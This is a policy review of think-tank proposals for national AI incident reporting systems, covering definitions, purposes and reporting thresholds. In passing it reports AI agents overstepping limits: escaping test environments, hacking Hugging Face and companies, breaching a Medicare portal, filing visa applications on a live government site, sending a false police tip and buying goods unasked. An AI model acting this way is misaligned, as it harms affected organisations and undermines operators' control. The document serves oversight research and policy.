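# Think-tank designs for national AI incident reporting systems

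## The published designs and the terms they use

AI incident reporting is the practice of notifying an outside body, usually a government agency, that an AI system has caused harm or nearly did. The agency collects the reports, investigates some of them, and uses its findings to prevent similar failures. This purpose is called safety learning, as opposed to assigning blame or penalties. Other industries have worked this way for decades. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) tracks aviation incidents, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tracks medical device failures.

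A report is a formal notification to a designated authority about a qualifying event. A company that logs a failure in its own bug tracker has not reported it in this sense, because nobody outside the company sees the entry. Reporting also differs from information sharing. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes information sharing as a continuous exchange among developers, researchers and governments.

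Neither the US nor the UK government has an incident reporting system for AI in general. Policy institutes in both countries have published designs for one since early 2024, and several of these designs take their terms from the same source.

### Incident, near miss and hazard

That place is the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy democracies. Writing for it, Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, divide events by whether harm has actually happened. An AI incident is an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to harm. Four kinds of harm count:

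- injury to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

An AI hazard is an event or condition that could plausibly lead to any of these. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, by chance or because someone intervened. The OECD classifies near misses as hazards.

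Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) mentions a user who asked an AI agent to check the price of eggs, and the agent bought them. The OECD treats financial loss as harm to property, so the purchase is a very small AI incident. If the user had cancelled the order before the shop took the money, it would have been a near miss. An agent that holds a shopper's card details and can order without asking is a hazard from its first day of use, even if it never buys anything.

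The definitions of "incident" are broad, counting psychological harm as harm to health and deliberate misuse as use. A system can also cause an incident before its release, for instance if its developer infringes copyright by training it on proprietary material. Perset and Aranda rank two categories above the ordinary incident. A serious incident involves harm such as a death or an irreversible disruption of infrastructure. An AI disaster is more severe still and may exceed a community's capacity to cope.

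US federal agencies have since adopted terms that differ from these. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from NIST, NSA and CISA, defines a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set, whether or not they cause harm. ("Super intelligence" is the current administration's term for advanced AI.) When a practice copy of a government form would not load, one of Anthropic's models found the real form on a live State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications there over May and August 2026. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, thinks the episode looks a lot like a control incident. In the OECD's terms, it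 looks more like a near miss. The federal term "near-miss" is a step further removed from harm, since it covers events that only risked becoming control incidents. Two offices using the different vocabularies could count the same month's events and reach very different totals.

### How governments find out now

The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, told Bloomberg Government in December 2025 that US officials typically learn of AI failures from the media. Shaffer Shane had already described the same problem in the UK in *AI incident reporting*, a June 2024 paper from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) had no central, up-to-date picture of AI failures, and Shaffer Shane wanted it to stop finding out about new kinds of harm "through the news".

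In 2026 the companies became the other main source, and they decided when to disclose. OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It waited a month to tell the Australian government, and then wrote to a general public inbox. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) recounts both cases. It also credits OpenAI with publishing a technical report and allowing a third party to investigate after OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

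Companies themselves do not always learn of incidents early. An Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. According to Hoefer, Anthropic noticed in late September and told the department in early October. Automated monitoring has gaps in more routine settings too. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

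A note from the AI Incident Database, a public archive of AI failures, observes that the organisations best able to understand such failures are also the most reluctant to document them. *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025), a brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), adds that private companies hold most of the information about how AI systems perform after release, and that policymakers cannot access it.

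The United States has no general national requirement to report AI incidents. Fischer and Presta, writing on 30 November 2026, find no federal law that clearly requires companies to report even a breakout from a test environment, and the federal key practices, which include notifying government, are voluntary. The UK does not appear to have a general requirement either. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counts 44 British provisions on general-purpose AI, including recommendations as well as duties, and only two concern serious incidents. At state level in the US, California's SB 53 requires developers of the most capable models to report incidents, and New York's RAISE Act will do so from the beginning of 2027, as will a similar law in Illinois.

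All three state laws cover a narrow class of "critical safety incidents", and which incidents should qualify is disputed. California officials said the Hugging Face breach did not meet their threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from GovAI, a think tank that studies AI governance.

The federal government may go further. In October a White House task force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and it put an under secretary in charge of designing a disclosure process. So far, no statute or procedure backs this instruction. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin dated 2 November, still lists the sharing of incident information among areas for future work.

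### The public databases

Three public collections partly fill the gap. The non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative runs the AI Incident Database, which accepts submissions from anyone and has a leaderboard to encourage them. The database covers both alleged harms and "near harm" events. The AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) also accepts public submissions.

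The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a daily pipeline that starts from a news service processing more than 150,000 articles. Software groups the articles into events, about 1,000 of which concern AI on an average day. Two language models then sort those events into incidents, hazards and unrelated matter, and another model writes the summaries. The methodology gives the average number of resulting entries per day as around 10 in one place and 30 in another.

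All three depend heavily on what is already public. AIAAIC defines an incident as an event "that becomes public", which excludes failures that stay inside a company. The OECD acknowledges that its monitor probably captures only a subset of events, and it does not verify the articles. Near misses are the least likely to be recorded, because the press seldom reports a harm that someone prevented. News articles also lack the system logs that an investigator would need to find a cause.

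This affects how to read the statistics that advocates of reporting often quote. Shaffer Shane's figure of more than 10,000 safety incidents since 2014 is a count of incidents recorded by news outlets. Bloomberg Government cites a rise of almost 50% in the OECD's numbers between April and October 2025. AI systems may well have failed more often over those months, but journalists may also have written about them more, and a database built from press reports cannot distinguish between the two. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* treats the same data more cautiously, as a record of how media attention moves between themes.

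### The designs

*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, published in March 2024 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), is the earliest and broadest of the full designs. In it, Ren Bin Lee Dixon and Heather Frase propose a federated framework, in which a central authority sets minimum requirements and separate agencies and other bodies adapt and apply them. Reports would arrive through three channels. Mandatory reporting places a legal duty on named organisations. Voluntary reporting lets organisations and professionals report events they have no duty to report, and citizen reporting is open to the public, journalists and watchdog groups. In January 2025, Dixon and Frase published a list of what a mandatory report should contain. Sidhu and colleagues note that this second paper uses "AI incident" to cover near misses too, which the OECD's definition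 does not.

By contrast, Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, proposed a voluntary AI Incident Reporting Hub (AIIRH) in *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024), which the Federation of American Scientists published. The hub would probably sit at NIST, a non-regulatory agency that cannot fine or sanction the organisations that report to it. Contributors could file confidential reports, which means the hub would know who wrote them but would not disclose it. In an anonymous report, not even the hub would know the author. *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* (Robusto, 2025) updated the proposal in January 2025 and kept its main features.

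The British paper, from CLTR, is more a starting plan than a full design. It recommends three next steps for DSIT, beginning with the government's own use of AI. In the Stanford brief, Lindsey Gailmard, Drew Spence and Daniel Ho argue for a system that officials could build in stages without a large new agency.

Other proposals are about a page long. In *Tracking AI Incidents and Vulnerabilities*, a commentary for the Center for Data Innovation, Castro asks Congress for two national databases, one for incidents and one for weaknesses in AI models. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) makes much the same request in *Pass the AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2024), which supports a bill. The Future Society set out its proposal in a few sentences in the Bloomberg Government interview.

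| Publisher | Date | Country | Type of document | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Full designs** | | | | |
| CSET | March 2024 | US | Research report | Federated framework with mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting |
| CSET | January 2025 | US | Research report | Standard contents for a mandatory report |
| CLTR, by Shaffer Shane | June 2024 | UK | Policy paper | Three first steps for DSIT |
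| Americans for Responsible Innovation, by Croxton and colleagues and Robusto | June 2024, updated January 2025 | US | Policy memos | Voluntary, confidential hub, probably at NIST |
| Stanford HAI | June 2025 | US | Issue brief | Adverse event reporting for AI systems in use, built in stages |
| **Short recommendations** | | | | |
| Center for Data Innovation, by Castro | April 2024 | US | Commentary | National databases of incidents and vulnerabilities |
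| ITIF | May 2024 | US | One-paragraph recommendation | Pass a bill to standardise incident tracking |
| The Future Society, in Bloomberg Government | December 2025 | US | Interview | National database, with a duty to report only the gravest events |
| **Changes to existing regimes** | | | | |
| GovAI | September 2026 | US states and EU | Policy brief | Seven changes, including a duty to report near misses |

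*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) is much cited but does not belong in the table because it does not recommend a particular system. It breaks the design problem into seven dimensions, examines nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries, and explains when a given choice might be suitable. The paper first circulated in November 2025, and RAND lists it among its external publications. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) does recommend a system, but for threats to national security rather than AI harm in general.

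Almost all of this work predates the breakouts of 2026, and some of it fits them poorly. The Stanford brief and the national security proposal both deal with AI systems after release, whereas the agents that hacked Hugging Face were undergoing a security evaluation. AIIRH fits better because it was designed with a laboratory that finds a dangerous capability before release in mind. Zaheed Kara's brief for GovAI responds to the new cases and would extend reporting duties to training, evaluation and internal use. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, a memo from the Citizens and Technology Lab, worry about a different gap and call for independent reporting on open models and agents. Researchers at the University of Toronto showed in June 2026 that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads, and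 a reporting duty on a few large developers would not obviously cover that.

Outside the US and UK, governments have moved more visibly than institutes. Australia, like Britain, has only two provisions on serious incidents in the twenty-jurisdiction survey. In September 2026 it proposed national standards that could require companies to report "rogue AI" incidents, according to *AI companies would need to report 'rogue' incidents under proposed laws* (cmwlsn, 2026). An opinion column by Tsipursky urges Australia to start a register of near misses without waiting for legislation, beginning with government agencies and high-impact systems. In October Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, suggested a voluntary pilot in which countries would share reports of AI failures and near misses. Finland and Norway said expert-level talks would follow, according to *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to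 Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (EconoTimes, 2026), but nobody has set a timetable.

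## Deciding what the system is for

A government's reasons for collecting incident reports determine much of the system's design. An agency trying to contain a cyberattack needs a report within hours and the name of someone to call. An agency studying why AI agents exceed their instructions can wait weeks for a fuller account and may not need a name. The published designs pursue several purposes, which sometimes require incompatible choices.

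### The purposes the designs name

Shaffer Shane names three purposes for a UK system. DSIT would monitor how AI causes harm in real settings, so that it could correct how the UK regulates and deploys AI. It would coordinate a quick response to major incidents and investigate their causes afterwards. It would also look for early warnings of larger harms, which the government's AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute) and its central AI risk team could use in their assessments.

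Britain leaves most AI regulation to the existing regulators in each sector. Some of them collect incident reports, but Shaffer Shane doubts that these will capture the new harms that advanced AI brings, and lists four groups of incidents that DSIT would miss:

- failures of highly capable general models, such as discrimination or misaligned agents
- failures in the government's own use of AI, which could wrongly stop someone's benefits, cause a miscarriage of justice or misgrade a student's exam
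- deliberate misuse, for instance in disinformation campaigns or the development of biological weapons
- harm from AI companions, tutors and therapists, which people may trust deeply and tell a great deal about themselves (in 2023 an AI system encouraged a Belgian man to end his own life)

No single way of collecting reports suits all four. If a faulty system stops people's benefits, there may be hundreds of similar cases, and an official can look for the pattern at the end of the month. A report of work on a biological weapon may need a response the same day. Wei and Heim left emergency response out of their study partly because it needs a very different kind of system.

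The Stanford researchers want evidence to base regulation on. Testing before release cannot anticipate everything a general-purpose model will do in use, so officials need to know what happens afterwards. Stanford HAI warns against repeating what happened with social media, where platforms were not required to monitor or report harm systematically and policymakers reacted only after crises such as the harm to users' mental health.

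*Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) makes the case at greater length. It argues that regulating AI in the United States faces four obstacles: nobody knows the full range of risks, companies know much more than officials do, politicians treat safety and innovation as competing goals, and agencies are short of money and staff. The US AI Safety Institute had a budget of $10 million in 2024, while Anthropic secured $4 billion from Amazon alone.

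Incident reports would help most by filling gaps in knowledge. Agencies such as the FDA and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can already order recalls and enforce safety rules for products that contain AI. Reports would show where these powers are enough and where Congress would have to add to them. They might also show that a feared harm is rare.

Gailmard and colleagues concede that officials cannot judge the size of a risk from the number of reports unless they also know how much people use the AI system. A hundred complaints about a medical chatbot would be alarming after a thousand conversations but reassuring after a billion. A government that wants evidence for regulation therefore needs usage figures from companies as well as incident reports, and companies may be no more willing to share the figures than the reports.

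Croxton and colleagues want the AIIRH to supply data for standards and best practices, so they would collect as widely as they can. The hub would accept everything the OECD counts as an incident or a hazard, on a form that has room for a lot of detail but requires very little.

Ortega (2025), in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, focuses much more narrowly on events that could kill thousands of people within months. He borrows from nuclear power, aviation and research on dangerous pathogens, which already face such risks. Before releasing a frontier system, a company would write a "national security case" arguing that the system poses no unacceptable threat of this kind. Any later event that weakened a claim in that document would count as an incident. If a company had claimed that its model could not help an amateur attack the electricity grid,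 and then found an amateur using it to do so, it would have 24 hours to tell the government.

This keeps the burden on companies low but leaves out much of what worries Shaffer Shane. If a model wrongly stopped thousands of people's benefits, nobody would have to report the error, because it would not weaken any claim about national security.

### Seven choices that follow

The policy goal is the first of Wei and Heim's seven dimensions. The table lists the options for each dimension and shows how they apply to the AIIRH and to Ortega's regime.

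| Dimension | Wei and Heim's options | AIIRH | Ortega's regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Safety learning or accountability | Learning | Countering national security threats |
| Who reports, and to whom | Users, victims, third parties, employees, companies or governments; to a company, a private database or a public body | Anyone, to a non-regulatory agency | Frontier AI companies, to an agency with binding powers |
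| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | All three | Extreme threats to national security |
| Closeness to harm | Hazard, hazardous situation, near miss or actual harm | All of these | Any event that weakens a claim in the national security case |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary | Mandatory |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential on request | Agency knows the company |
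| Action after a report | Sharing, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action | Mainly sharing, with some public access | Containment, investigation and compulsory changes |

A "hazardous situation" is a hazard that has reached a setting where it could do harm, such as a released model with a dangerous capability.

The two designs differ in every row, and most of the differences follow from the one in the first row. Croxton and colleagues' system needs a large and varied set of reports, so it makes reporting easy and safe. Ortega's system needs quick reports of a few extreme events, and it cannot depend on companies to volunteer them.

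Many proposals do not specify what the system is for. Wei and Heim reviewed 30 articles, gathered in 2023 and early 2024, that discussed or proposed AI incident reporting. Only three covered all seven dimensions. Eighteen did not discuss whether reporting would be mandatory, and 14 did not discuss what the recipient would do with a report. An author who has not decided these things can promise that one system will improve safety, punish negligence and build public trust, because the proposal is not yet detailed enough to require a choice between those goals.

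### Learning against accountability

Wei and Heim think that safety learning and accountability often call for opposite design choices. By accountability they mean holding organisations responsible for past harm, through penalties or required corrections, and deterring others from similar carelessness. Their argument for keeping the two apart has four steps:

1. Learning depends on information that companies and their staff hold, much of it about near misses that no outsider noticed.
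2. Where no law compels them to share it, they will hold it back if a report could cost them something.
3. Accountability works by imposing exactly such a cost.
4. An agency that can punish will therefore lose the voluntary reports it needs for learning, so a government that wants both may have to build two systems.

Suppose a company's AI agent breaks into a customer's payroll system, and an engineer stops it before it changes anything. Nobody outside the company knows. If an agency could fine the company for poor controls, reporting the event would give the agency evidence against it, while keeping quiet would probably avoid a fine. The threat of a fine therefore makes the company likely to keep quiet, in which case the agency can neither learn from the event nor penalize the company for it.

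The best evidence for this view comes from aviation. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) collects voluntary reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and other aviation workers. NASA runs it for the FAA, the airline regulator, but does not regulate airlines itself. NASA removes identifying details, and the FAA cannot use the reports in enforcement, with certain exceptions. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975.

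Protection from punishment is not enough, however. The Federal Railroad Administration copied the model and also had NASA run its programme, but only 23 of about 800 US railroad companies took part, and some of those later withdrew because they thought it was ineffective. Companies also need a positive reason to report, and an AI developer that guards its technical details from competitors may respond more like the railroads than the pilots.

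Wei and Heim also say that systems with both goals are rare in practice, but their method could hardly have found one. They sorted 28 existing reporting channels by whether each was for learning, treating the two goals as mutually exclusive, and marked 15 as learning systems. They acknowledge in an appendix that the goals may overlap. For instance, they put the FDA's MedWatch programme on the accountability side, yet Gailmard and colleagues credit it with helping to identify unsafe products and guide regulatory decisions.

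Some cases in the table don't fit the argument well. For example, under the FAA's Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program, companies voluntarily report to their own regulator. Wei and Heim class the program as a learning system and list audits, but no regulatory action, as the consequence of a report. If that is right, a regulator can receive voluntary reports from the companies it oversees, provided they believe it will not use its powers against them. The promises a recipient has made and kept may matter more than who the recipient is.

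The argument is also mainly about voluntary reports. A legal duty to report changes the calculation by penalizing silence, though it does not remove the conflict. Companies that expect their records to end up in court may deliberately keep fewer of them, as Wei and Heim note, and a regulator cannot demand an analysis that nobody wrote. But accountability can also prevent harm directly. Wei and Heim cite a study by Kesari, which found that mandatory reporting of cybersecurity incidents to state attorneys general reduced identity theft complaints by 10.1% on average, possibly because it deterred unsafe practices. A government that gave up accountability to protect learning would also lose this effect.

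### One framework for both

CSET wants a single federated framework to do both jobs. Its reports would help researchers and policymakers understand how AI causes harm, and sending them to an independent outside body would promote accountability. A new investigation agency would look for root causes and recommend safety measures, and Dixon and Frase expect its scrutiny to keep companies accountable.

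Their best evidence comes from hospitals. New York's mandatory system recorded 11,028 adverse events between 1998 and 2003. Over a similar period, the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals and runs a national voluntary system, received 176 reports from the state. The mandatory system collected far more data to learn from, which is evidence against the claim that learning depends on voluntary reports.

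The gap probably overstates what the mandate achieved, because the Joint Commission asks about events that cause death, permanent harm or severe temporary harm, and New York may have counted milder ones. Dixon and Frase also say that New York used its data to write new protocols in 2001, after which operations on the wrong patient or the wrong part of the body fell from 25 in 2002 to 17 in 2003. With numbers this small, a fall over one year could easily be chance. Still, the hospital figures are a real problem for the view that learning requires a purely voluntary system. They suggest that for serious events, which are hard to hide, a duty to report may produce more knowledge than a promise of leniency.

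A duty to report near misses is harder to enforce because officials may not know that they happened, so the company's willingness to report matters again. Whether CSET's three channels avoid the conflict depends on how reports are handled after they arrive, since separate channels do not by themselves prevent an enforcement agency from reading a voluntary report.

CSET's design makes this question more pressing because its main attraction is that agencies would collect and pool comparable data. Pooling helps analysts spot a fault that appears in both hospitals and banks, but it could also expose a company's voluntary report to a regulator the company never meant to tell. Dixon and Frase suggest that voluntary reports should usually go to a government agency or a professional group, but they do not say whether enforcers could use them. Removing names before pooling would help, though there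 are so few frontier developers that a detailed account might identify the company anyway.

US transport already combines the two goals by dividing the work among agencies. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and recommends changes but cannot impose them, while NHTSA can enforce safety standards on the roads. In aviation, the FAA runs a public hotline whose reports can lead to regulatory action, and NASA separately receives protected reports from aviation workers. A passenger's complaint can therefore start an enforcement case without anyone using a pilot's confidential account. Wei and Heim recommend a similar split for AI, with a voluntary system for learning and a separate citizen reporting system that could prompt audits. They disagree with CSET less than it first appears, because separate channels can share a framework if it has firm rules about which reports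 an enforcer may see and what it may do with them.

Even the AIIRH, whose only purpose is learning, lacks such a rule. Croxton and colleagues chose a host with no enforcement powers, but they would let its staff pass incidents to the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission. They say the hub should take steps to minimise retribution against organisations that reported voluntarily, but they don't specify those steps, which a company's lawyer would want to know before the company filed its first report.

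Gailmard and colleagues would instead write the protection into the rules. Under their "safe harbour", a company that reported promptly and openly would escape punishment unless it had been wilfully negligent or had committed misconduct. This could work even if a regulator received the report, much as the FAA's disclosure programme appears to. The exception weakens the promise, because a company whose agent has just broken into someone else's network cannot be sure how an official will later judge its controls. The promise is therefore least reassuring for the most serious events. For those, they would require reporting by law, and keep voluntary reporting for lesser harms.

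## Defining which events are reportable

A government that requires reports of serious events and invites reports of lesser ones needs a reporting threshold, a rule for which events a company must report. The agency will hear nothing until somebody gets hurt if the threshold is too high, and its staff will spend their time reading about trivial errors if it is too low.

### From the widest scope to the narrowest

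The AIIRH has the widest scope of the published designs because it would accept hazards as well as incidents. For example, a model that could help someone build a biological weapon would be reportable before anyone outside the laboratory had used it. The hub would also accept much more ordinary cases, such as one Robusto mentions in which a tenant-screening company accused of discriminating against Black and Hispanic applicants agreed to pay over $2 million and change its system.

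Croxton and colleagues want this breadth because there is no settled definition of an AI safety incident. The hub would use the OECD's terms "at least initially", and NIST could work out categories from a large and varied collection of real cases. A loose definition is workable in a voluntary system because no company breaks the law by misjudging what counts. A legal duty with the same scope would be unworkable, since almost any capable AI agent could plausibly cause harm and its developer would have a hazard to report for as long as the agent was in use.

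CSET's first paper proposed a duty to report "covered incidents" but did not specify which incidents were covered. Dixon and Frase (2025), in *AI Incidents*, address this by separating near misses from hazards, which the OECD groups together. A self-driving car has a near miss if it runs a stop sign and, by luck, there is no other car at the junction. The same car parked in a garage is a hazard if its software cannot recognise stop signs. Companies would have to report incidents and near misses, while hazards would be better suited to voluntary reporting.

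Dixon and Frase include near misses in the legal duty to report because these events differ from incidents only in their outcome and show what prevented the harm. If a pharmacist catches a dangerous dose that an AI system recommended, other hospitals can learn from the report about both the error and the check that caught it.

CSET's scheme excludes broader risks, both systemic ones, such as AI making people's ideologies more alike, and hypothetical ones, such as easier access to biological weapons. Such risks rarely need the same urgent response, and reports about them could "inundate the system". A laboratory that discovered a weapons capability would therefore be an ideal contributor to the AIIRH, but under CSET's scheme it could at most report the discovery voluntarily as a hazard. The discovery might even count as only a hypothetical risk, which the system does not collect.

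The reporting duty CSET proposes is still very broad because it has no minimum severity. For example, it would cover an AI agent buying a box of eggs without permission. Dixon and Frase leave a severity scale to later research and expect regulators to refine the scope once they have more data.

Dixon and Frase's definition of a near miss has a similar problem, because it includes harm that someone or something "intercepted". AI companies' filters intercept potential harm all the time, for instance when they block a request for a phishing email. If every block counted, a large developer might have to file thousands of reports a day, but Dixon and Frase do not say what distinguishes a near miss from a routine block.

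Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, would require much less reporting. In the institute's *Tracking AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, he argues for "a more focused approach on critical incidents" that involve very specific capabilities. He says sweeping requirements would be cumbersome for companies and might not produce much useful information. He adds that reporting could expose companies to lawsuits, in which case the policy would have little chance of adoption.

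Thierer's first argument is a good argument against a reporting duty with no severity floor. The second doesn't favour a narrow scope in particular, since critical incidents are the most likely to end up in court. It better supports limiting how litigants can use the reports. A focus on specific capabilities would also miss serious harm from ordinary software, such as the benefits errors that fall outside Ortega's regime.

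Shaffer Shane leaves the scope open at first. DSIT would begin with the most urgent gap that its stakeholders identify, and might eventually collect every AI incident report that UK regulators receive. This limits the damage from a bad first choice, but DSIT would still need a threshold for reporting incidents in the first gap.

### Deciding in advance with a national security case

Ortega's regime is also narrow, but it is more original in having companies do most of the defining before any incident occurs. He objects to the OECD's phrase "could plausibly lead to" because people would have to apply it during an emergency. Suppose a company realises that someone will use its model to strengthen an attack that floods a water treatment plant's computers with traffic. If nobody on call knows much about cybersecurity or water systems, the team may be unable to tell whether the attack could plausibly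 threaten national security.

The national security case is an adaptation of the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. It would work like this:

1. Before release, the company makes a broad claim, for example that its model poses no unacceptable cyber threat.
2. It divides this into narrower claims about particular users and attacks. One might be that the model cannot help a technical person who is not a security expert to find and exploit software vulnerabilities in a realistic setting.
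3. It supports each narrow claim with evidence. It could ask novices to look for vulnerabilities with and without the model, and check whether the model made them any better at it.
4. After release, staff compare events with the claims. If an event weakens one of them, the company must report it, whether or not it did any harm.

The staff in the last step only have to judge whether a claim still holds, not estimate how bad things might have become. The rule therefore covers near misses without a separate definition of them.

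Ortega takes this approach from industries that already report failed safeguards. In 2024, an American nuclear operator notified the regulator that a plant's secondary containment, which helps keep radiation in after a meltdown, had not worked for eight hours. There was no sign of a meltdown. To make the report, the operator only had to know that the safeguard was down.

The weak point is that the companies write the claims. Ortega concedes that they would have an incentive to make as few as possible, because each claim is one more that an event could weaken. He suggests that the agency could review each case before release and require some broad claims, including one that the list of risks is complete. An unforeseen attack would then weaken at least that claim.

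This solution brings back some of the original difficulty. It is not obviously easier to judge quickly whether an event weakens the claim that a model poses no "unacceptable" cyber risk than whether the event could plausibly cause harm. Ortega also does not say how much evidence it takes to weaken a claim. If one apparent novice writes working malware with the model's help, the model may be more dangerous than the company thought, or the user may have been an expert. The method works best with narrow, testable claims, but companies have the least reason to volunteer such claims.

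Another limit is that the regime starts only at public release, though Ortega notes that companies could in principle also write these cases for internal use.

### The value and cost of near misses

The main evidence for collecting near misses comes from hospitals. Wei and Heim cite a study of MRI safety reports at one large academic medical centre. Less than 1% of the reported incidents caused major harm, 18% caused minor or temporary harm, and 82% caused none. If the centre had collected only reports of major harm, it would have missed more than 99% of these incidents. Wei and Heim also cite an estimate of up to 300 near misses for every harmful event.

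Near-miss ratios from other fields are not a safe basis for predicting how many near misses AI will produce. In an old rule of industrial safety, Heinrich proposed 300 near misses for every 29 minor injuries and one major injury. *Quality indicators for ICU*, a set of guidelines for intensive care in India, points out that this ratio, often called a law, was only an estimate. *Understanding nurses' experiences with near‐miss error reporting omissions in large hospitals* cites a figure of about 7,700 near misses for each serious medical accident. The ratio depends heavily on what people count as a near miss and as serious.

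The 82% is also a share of reports, and staff do not report everything they see. *Planned improvement actions based on patient safety incident reports in Estonian hospitals* found that about 40% of 1,973 reports at two hospitals involved no harm. At a South African hospital the share was only 27.5%, even counting near misses, according to *Nature and type of patient-reported safety incidents at a tertiary hospital*. Under-reporting probably explains part of the variation. In a survey of 2,200 operating-room nurses in China, 1,551 had seen at least one near miss in the previous year, but only 478 of those had formally reported one (*Perceived reporting-system function, reporting barriers, and formal near-miss reporting*).

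Despite these problems, the data support the more modest conclusion that an agency waiting for grave events will have few cases to learn from. Even in Estonia, where the harmless share was much lower than in the MRI study, the hospitals received 782 reports of no harm and only 45 of severe harm or death. Wei and Heim also cite research suggesting that organisations that reduce their near misses can reduce harmful events as well.

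A low reporting threshold first burdens the people who write the reports. A nurse in *Fix and forget or fix and report*, a study based on interviews with hospital staff, describes picking up the wrong bag of intravenous fluid during a busy shift, noticing, and putting it back. Under the official rule this is a near miss and requires a report, but "we would drown in paperwork if we did that". Some staff had quietly adopted a narrower rule and did not count it as a near miss when a doctor wrote an order in the wrong patient's chart but had the chance to correct it. Such unofficial rules may be worse for learning than a high official threshold, because people reading the reports cannot tell what threshold staff actually used.

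Too many reports can also overload the recipient. The World Health Organization warns, in guidelines quoted in *Creating European guidelines for Chiropractic Incident Reporting and Learning Systems (CIRLS)*, that if a system asks for every error, "the number may be overwhelming". Overload is not inevitable, since the Estonian hospitals received about a thousand reports a year and planned improvements in response to 83% of them. But those were local staff dealing with their own wards, whereas a national AI agency would receive reports from many companies and know much less about each one.

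Unlike nurses, AI developers have software that already logs much of what their systems do. CSET's first paper recommends exploring automated data collection, which could greatly reduce the work of reporting near misses, though not the work of understanding them. A reporting duty could instead cover only near misses in which luck or the last remaining safeguard prevented the harm. It would then exclude the phishing request that a filter blocked, but include an agent that got past every filter before an engineer happened to notice it.

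### Four ways to write a threshold

A vague threshold lets companies decide what to disclose. Wei and Heim give the example of NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, whose requirements did not make clear which documents about safety defects car manufacturers had to hand over. During investigations, manufacturers denied that defects existed, gave confusing answers, and insisted that the faults NHTSA had identified were not related to safety. One manufacturer later issued a voluntary recall for those faults.

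AI proposals contain similar loopholes. The Secure AI Act, a 2024 bill that Robusto's memo supports, defines an AI safety incident as an event that increases the risk of an AI system causing harm. A routine update or a sudden rise in the number of users might do that, and a company's lawyers could defend almost any answer about whether such an event counts as an incident.

Precise wording can also leave loopholes. When some states exempted encrypted data from their breach-reporting laws, companies did not report breaches even where thieves had taken the encryption key too. Wei and Heim describe several ways to write a threshold and say it is unclear which would suit AI. The table shows four of them, using rules that they and Ortega collected. The AI examples are hypothetical.

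| What triggers a report | Existing rule | Possible AI version | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | EU AI Act: an AI system leads to "the death of a person, or serious harm to a person's health" | A chatbot's advice puts a user in hospital | The report comes after the harm, and the company may deny that its system was the cause |
| System behaviour | US nuclear rules: a reactor's protection system activates, automatically or by hand | An agent gets out of its test environment | The company may not notice the behaviour |
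| Breach of procedure | FAA: a pilot deviates from the rules of flight | An engineer gives an agent access that company policy forbids | A company with few internal rules has little to breach |
| Fixed list | US accident investigators: a fire in flight, or a crew member too ill to work | An agent makes a payment without permission | New kinds of failure are not on the list |

Nuclear power and aviation can rely on lists of specific behaviours because decades of experience have shown which malfunctions come before disasters. AI developers have much less experience to draw on. Before 2026, few people would have thought to list an AI agent filing visa applications on a live government website. A rule based on outcomes is better at covering events nobody predicted, but it applies only after they have hurt someone.

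The FAA gets around this by combining a general definition with examples. It defines an incident as an occurrence that "affects or could affect the safety of operations" and lists examples such as near mid-air collisions. The examples make it clear that common cases are reportable, while the definition can also cover new ones. An AI agency could do the same and add examples as voluntary reports reveal new failures. Companies would still argue about events covered only by the general definition, as the car makers did, but they would have less room to argue about familiar ones.

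### Disagreements at the Athens Roundtable

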